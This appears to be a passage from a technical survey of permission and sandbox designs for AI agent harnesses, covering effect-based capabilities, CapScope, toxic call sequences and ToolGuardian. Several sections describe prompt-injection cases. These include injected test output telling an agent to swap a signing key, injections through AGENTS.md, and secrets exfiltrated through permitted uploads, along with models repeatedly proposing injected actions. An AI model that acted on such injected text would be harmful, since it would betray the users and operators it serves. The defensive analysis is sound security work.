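The `run_sql` call deletes the customer's record, just as `delete_customer` would have. Every check on names has worked as designed. The allowlist contains `run_sql`, and neither a placeholder nor a token mask for `delete_customer` affects this call. The call also passes the schema check, which requires only that the query is text. The payment service compares each refund with a price in the same database, so a query that raised the price of a chair would also allow a larger refund.

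The shop wants to prevent an effect, which is the change a call makes or the information it moves. A tool's name describes its effect well only if the tool does one thing. Shells, code interpreters and general database tools take a small program as their argument, so a single name covers almost everything the account the tool runs under can do.

### What remains after removing the named tools

Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, asked a commercial coding agent to list its tools in one session and sort them by effect. The agent listed 143 tools with ten kinds of effect. For each effect, Takashita then removed every tool that declared it, except the shell, and checked whether the agent could still produce it:

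| Still possible through the shell | No longer possible |
|---|---|
| writing files | changing an external service |
| starting processes | publishing something |
| reaching the network | contacting a person |
| changing the code repository | starting another agent |
| reading secrets from the environment | scheduling a later action |

The shell couldn't produce the effects in the right-hand column because they all need a credential it didn't have, not because of the list. Removing only the shell would have blocked only the reading of secrets, because the agent had another tool for each of the other effects. The evidence is thin, since the agent classified its own tools from their descriptions and the inventory didn't account for any permission prompts on individual calls.

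Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, found the same pattern in the settings of real products. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a credentials file, and worked out which ones each setting makes possible. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, has a Plan mode that stops its main agent from using the ordinary file editor but leaves it the shell. Plan mode allows the same 537 outcomes as Build mode, which has the editor. The Plan mode in Google's Gemini CLI removes the shell, and the number of possible outcomes falls from 552 to 76. These counts don't measure how often an agent would cause the outcomes.

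Lists of names also go out of date. Takashita had written a trading program in which an AI component must never place orders. The program's tests searched the component's source code for forbidden words such as `place_order`, but no function had that name any more. The functions that bought and sold were called `_place` and `sell_qty`, and neither was on the list. He replaced the search with a checker that follows which functions call which others and reports any path from the AI component to a forbidden effect. When he planted eight violations, the checker caught all eight and the word search caught two.

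Takashita wrote the program, the checker and the violations, so a perfect score on that test is weak evidence. On a second program, the checker at first found three of the 11 entry points that could reach a dangerous function. It found the rest only after he fixed two blind spots.

### Permissions for effects

Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, describe CapScope, a harness for coding agents that grants permission for effects. They define a capability as a pair

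$$c = \mathrm{Cap}[e, \varphi]$$

where $e$ is an effect type and $\varphi$ is a condition on the arguments, which is either true or false. If the model proposes tool $t$ with arguments $a$, the capability covers the proposal when

$$\mathrm{eff}(t) = e \quad\text{and}\quad \varphi(a) \text{ is true}$$

Here $\mathrm{eff}(t)$ is the effect type that the harness has assigned to the tool. The harness runs a call only if the agent that proposed it holds at least one capability that covers it. CapScope uses three effect types for four tools:

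| Effect type | Tools | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Read | `read` | the path is a permitted folder or lies below one |
| Write | `write`, `edit` | the path is a permitted folder or lies below one |
| Exec | `bash` | each part of the command only reads or navigates, or starts with a permitted command |

If a developer adds a second editing tool and labels it Write, the existing limits on writing apply to it immediately. If the limits were tied to a list of tool names, someone would have to add the new tool to the list and repeat the limits for it.

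The conditions work only if the harness first converts the arguments to a standard form. CapScope resolves `..` (the parent folder) and symbolic links (entries that point to another location) in paths. It splits compound commands into their parts and each part into a list of words, and it rejects any command that contains another command for the shell to evaluate first. Permission to run the test runner `pytest` therefore covers `pytest tests/` but not a second command on the same line, which needs its own permission.

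### A file write, step by step

Suppose the shop's developers ask a coding agent to fix a rounding error in refunds. The project is in the folder `/shop`, and the agent has one capability for writing:

$$\mathrm{Cap}[\text{Write},\ \mathrm{within}(\mathrm{canon}(p),\ \texttt{/shop/src/refunds})]$$

The function $\mathrm{canon}$ puts the path $p$ in standard form, and $\mathrm{within}$ is true if the result is the given folder or lies below it. The model proposes `write` with the path `src/refunds/../limits.py` and some new content. CapScope handles the proposal as follows:

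1. The effect type of `write` is Write, which matches the capability.
2. The standard form of the path is `/shop/src/limits.py`.
3. That file isn't below `/shop/src/refunds`, so the condition is false.
4. No other capability covers the call, so the harness refuses it and tells the model.

A check on the raw text would have approved the call, because the path starts with `src/refunds/`. Permission to read the whole project wouldn't authorize the write, since Read and Write are different effect types. If the model proposes `src/refunds/rounding.py` instead, the path passes and the write goes ahead. The condition doesn't check the content, so it would also let the agent write a wrong refund formula to that file.

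`run_sql` fits this scheme poorly because CapScope gives each tool one effect type, and `run_sql` can read, change and delete data. The shop could treat queries as CapScope treats shell commands, by parsing each one and permitting only those that read from named tables. It would then depend on a parser that interprets every query exactly as the database does. A separate tool that connects with a read-only login would be safer.

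### Who grants the permissions

CapScope decides on permissions before the agent reads any file. A separate model call receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents, and predicts what the task will need. Ordinary code validates this prediction and freezes it as a ceiling for the whole task. When the main agent hands work to another agent, it requests a set of capabilities $C'$, and the harness grants only those that fit under the ceiling $D$:

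$$C'' = \{\,c' \in C' \mid \text{some } c \in D \text{ has } c' \preceq c\,\}$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means that the two capabilities have the same effect type and that the condition of $c'$ is no broader than that of $c$. A grant for the whole `src` folder can become a grant for one file, but never the reverse.

CapScope can give agents different permissions within one task. In Bouras and colleagues' example, a runner executes the tests and a patcher edits the code. The test output contains an attacker's instruction to replace a signing key in a source file. If both agents shared one policy, it would have to permit source file edits for the repair, so the runner could make the attacker's change. CapScope gives write permission only to the patcher, so it refuses the runner's call.

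CapScope wouldn't meet Mellafe Zuvic's requirement that no model output influence the policy, because a model drafts the ceiling. The risk is smaller than if the agent wrote its own rules during the run, since the drafting model has read nothing from the project except file names.

### How CapScope performed

Bouras and colleagues gave a team of four agents five small repairs to make in Python. They put an injected instruction in one of five places, such as the project's documentation or its test output. They tried each combination of repair and place three times under each of four kinds of permission, for 300 runs in total and 75 per kind of permission. The injected actions were ordinary, such as running a utility in the project, and left a harmless marker if they succeeded.

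| Permissions | Injected action ran | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything the user can do | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| one denylist of familiar hazards | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| one policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The denylist made almost no difference because it didn't cover ordinary actions such as running a project utility. Fitting the policy to the task prevented some attacks, but attacks fell most when each agent had separate permissions. An agent that works alone can't benefit from this. With CapScope in place, the model still proposed the injected action in 34 runs, so the check, rather than the model's judgement, stopped most attacks.

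All three successful attacks came through `AGENTS.md`, an instruction file that the agent loads automatically and any contributor to the project can edit. Bouras and colleagues explain that a subtask can be given broader permissions than it needs, and that injected text can influence how the main agent describes a subtask and therefore which permissions it passes on.

CapScope failed to complete seven repairs. In two, the initial prediction left out permission to edit the source. In two others, the runner worked out the correct edit, but the main agent never passed it to the patcher. The remaining three had passing tests but ran out of time. Refusals also took up time because the model often tried again, repeating the injected action in 27 of the 34 runs where it had proposed it. A person watching could have ended those attempts, but no one was monitoring the runs.

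These are small repairs with a single model, Qwen3.5-Flash, so larger jobs could need permissions that are harder to predict. Bouras and colleagues also point out gaps in the definition. `pytest` loads code from the project, so permission to run tests also permits running whatever that code contains. Commands that search or list files may do so outside the folders that the Read capability permits. CapScope therefore needs a sandbox around the processes that its permitted commands start.

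### Checking commands where they run

SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports on a survey by Adversa AI, which found that most of the agents' command filters parsed commands differently from the shell that runs them. A filter on command text can stop accidental mistakes early and give the model a clear explanation. But protecting the data requires a limit on the running process, regardless of the command's text.

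Claude Code has both kinds of control. Guidance from the University of Vermont explains that Claude Code's built-in file tools and the programs it starts from the shell reach the same files, but a control on one doesn't automatically cover the other. Course slides from UT Austin likewise explain that permission rules govern tool calls but not the processes those calls start.

According to Anthropic, the operating system enforces the sandbox for Claude Code's shell, so the sandbox's file limits apply to every program that a command starts. By default, those programs can write only in the working folder, but they can read almost any file on the computer. A developer who keeps passwords elsewhere on the machine has to explicitly block access to those folders. Network traffic goes through a separate proxy.

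*L3M* (2026) describes a harness that also uses effects to decide which tools the model sees. Each tool declares its effects, and the model receives only the tools whose effects its permissions allow. The shell tool has no network access, and the file tools resolve every path inside a fixed folder.

### Permitted actions in a harmful combination

Suppose the shop lets its billing agent use `search_orders`, which returns customers' addresses, and `email_supplier`, which is for asking suppliers about spare parts. There are good reasons to allow both of these narrow tools, but together they let the agent email a customer's address to a supplier. CapScope wouldn't prevent this, because each capability covers a single call and both calls are permitted.

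In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested a similar combination. A coding agent could read a configuration file that contained a secret, and some tasks required it to upload a status report to an approved service. The agent received injected instructions to send the secret too. They judged the results by the files and messages that arrived, not by the controls' own logs.

A sandbox without network access prevented all observed harm. It also blocked legitimate uploads, so the agent completed only 6 of 8 ordinary runs in a first set of tasks and 12 of 24 in a larger one. Singh and Srinivasa then let a program outside the sandbox send requests to approved addresses. The uploads worked again, but secrets also got through because the rule checked a message's destination but not its content.

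Checking the content helped, but the results depended on how the check worked. A check that looked for lines from the secret file let every ordinary task succeed but missed some disclosures. In a small follow-up, a stricter check required the content to match an approved publication exactly. It blocked both attacks, but also both harmless uploads, because their formatting differed. When the check standardized the formatting before comparing, both harmless uploads succeeded and both attacks still failed. That last result comes from four runs with one task and one local model.

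Another approach is to track effects across calls. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) records each agent's effects so far in a set $S$ and defines some combinations as toxic, such as reading sensitive data and sending something over the network. The harness refuses a call with effect $e$ if $S \cup \{e\}$ contains a toxic combination. In the shop, it would allow the search for the customer's order but refuse the email to the supplier.

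The record has to follow the data between agents. Suppose the billing agent looks up a customer and saves the address in a note, then a purchasing agent reads the note and writes to the supplier. Neither agent has done both the lookup and the writing, so the proposed harness marks any file an agent writes after reading sensitive data. An agent that later reads a marked file can't send anything outside until an authorised step has removed the sensitive content.

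### How ToolGuardian judges a sequence

Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, write rules about sequences in a logic language called answer set programming. A developer states facts and rules, and a solver works out which conclusions follow. In their main example, an agent first reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub. Each tool is harmless, and the task permits each call. ToolGuardian refuses the workflow because of a rule that amounts to this:

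$$\mathrm{risk} \Leftarrow \mathrm{before}(i,j) \wedge \mathrm{sensitive\_read}(i) \wedge \mathrm{external\_update}(j) \wedge \neg\,\mathrm{allowed\_flow}$$

$i$ and $j$ are two calls, and $\mathrm{allowed\_flow}$ is an exception written for a legitimate transfer. The rule uses the order of the calls and doesn't check whether any data passed from one to the other. In the shop, it would block an email asking a supplier for a spare chair leg if the agent had looked up a customer first, even if the email contained nothing about her. The shop would need an exception that checks the content of the email.

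Ravindran and Deochake wrote the same policy in three ways. The logic version used a solver, the heuristic version used ordinary code with scores and conditions, and in the third version a language model, gpt-oss-120b, read the facts and written instructions. All three received the same facts about the tools and the task. They then removed parts of the policy to see which parts mattered:

| Policy | Single calls correct | Sequences correct | Total correct |
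|---|---|---|---|
| any of the three, complete | 12 of 12 | 8 of 8 | 20 of 20 |
| heuristic, without rules on combinations | 12 of 12 | 4 of 8 | 16 of 20 |
| heuristic, simplified further | 10 of 12 | 2 of 8 | 12 of 20 |
| model, without explicit rules | not reported | not reported | 15 of 20 |

The perfect scores are weak evidence about new situations because Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios alongside the rules. The other rows are more useful. Without rules on combinations, the heuristic version still judged each individual call correctly but approved four harmful sequences. The model without explicit rules mostly erred by blocking legitimate scenarios. It blocked four of them and approved one forbidden scenario. The reported scores imply that only six of the 20 scenarios were legitimate.

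The choice among the three versions therefore depends on how much work and computation each requires and on how easily people can inspect the policy. The logic version shows which rule led to a refusal. Running the solver took negligible time, but people had to write the rules and exceptions. The model was easier to adapt, but used about 2,700 tokens of input and 590 of output for each decision.

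### Where the effect labels come from

Effect labels can be wrong, just as the category labels on tools from outside servers can. Ravindran and Deochake tested how much evidence a harness needs, using eight ordinary tools and eight malicious ones with unchanged descriptions. The policy had to decide which tools to reject before any agent used them. Each row of the table adds a source of evidence to those above it:

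| Evidence about the tool | Logic | Heuristic | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| its description | 50% correct | 50% correct | 50% correct |
| its requests to the operating system | 81% | 81% | 63% |
| its behaviour in a mock environment | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| its source code | 81% | 69% | 81% |

Descriptions alone gave results no better than chance. Watching the tools run helped most, but reading the source code made the results worse, because the code revealed powerful functions in honest tools as well. With source code, the heuristic version rejected five of the eight honest tools, while the logic version rejected two and restricted the other six. A powerful tool isn't necessarily malicious, but its name reveals less about what it can do than the name of any other kind of tool.

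### Would narrow tools be enough?

A simpler remedy is to remove `run_sql` and offer only tools that do one thing. In the Gemini figures, removing the shell eliminated most of the outcomes on Chen and colleagues' list. A narrow tool is also easier to label, and its arguments are easier to check than a program.

Narrow tools still need checks on their arguments and on whether the call fits the request. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of `send_money`, which lets the model choose any recipient unless a rule restricts that field. The address that went to the supplier also passed through two narrow tools.

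They also reduce flexibility. An agent limited to the 76 outcomes of Gemini's Plan mode can help plan a change to a program but can do little of the work. If the shop replaced `run_sql` with a tool for each kind of question, someone would have to write, label and test every tool, and the agent could not answer a new kind of question from a customer. A longer list would also make it harder for the model to choose the right tool. To avoid these problems, developers are likely to add another general tool.

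For customer support, the narrow tools are worth their drawbacks. Most conversations need the same few actions, a person can handle the rest, and an error can erase a customer's account. The shop should keep `run_sql` out of sessions with customers and, if its analysts need it, give it to a separate agent with a read-only login and no way to send messages. A coding agent can't work this way because much of its job is running programs that nobody anticipated. It needs the shell, inside a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses any command can reach.
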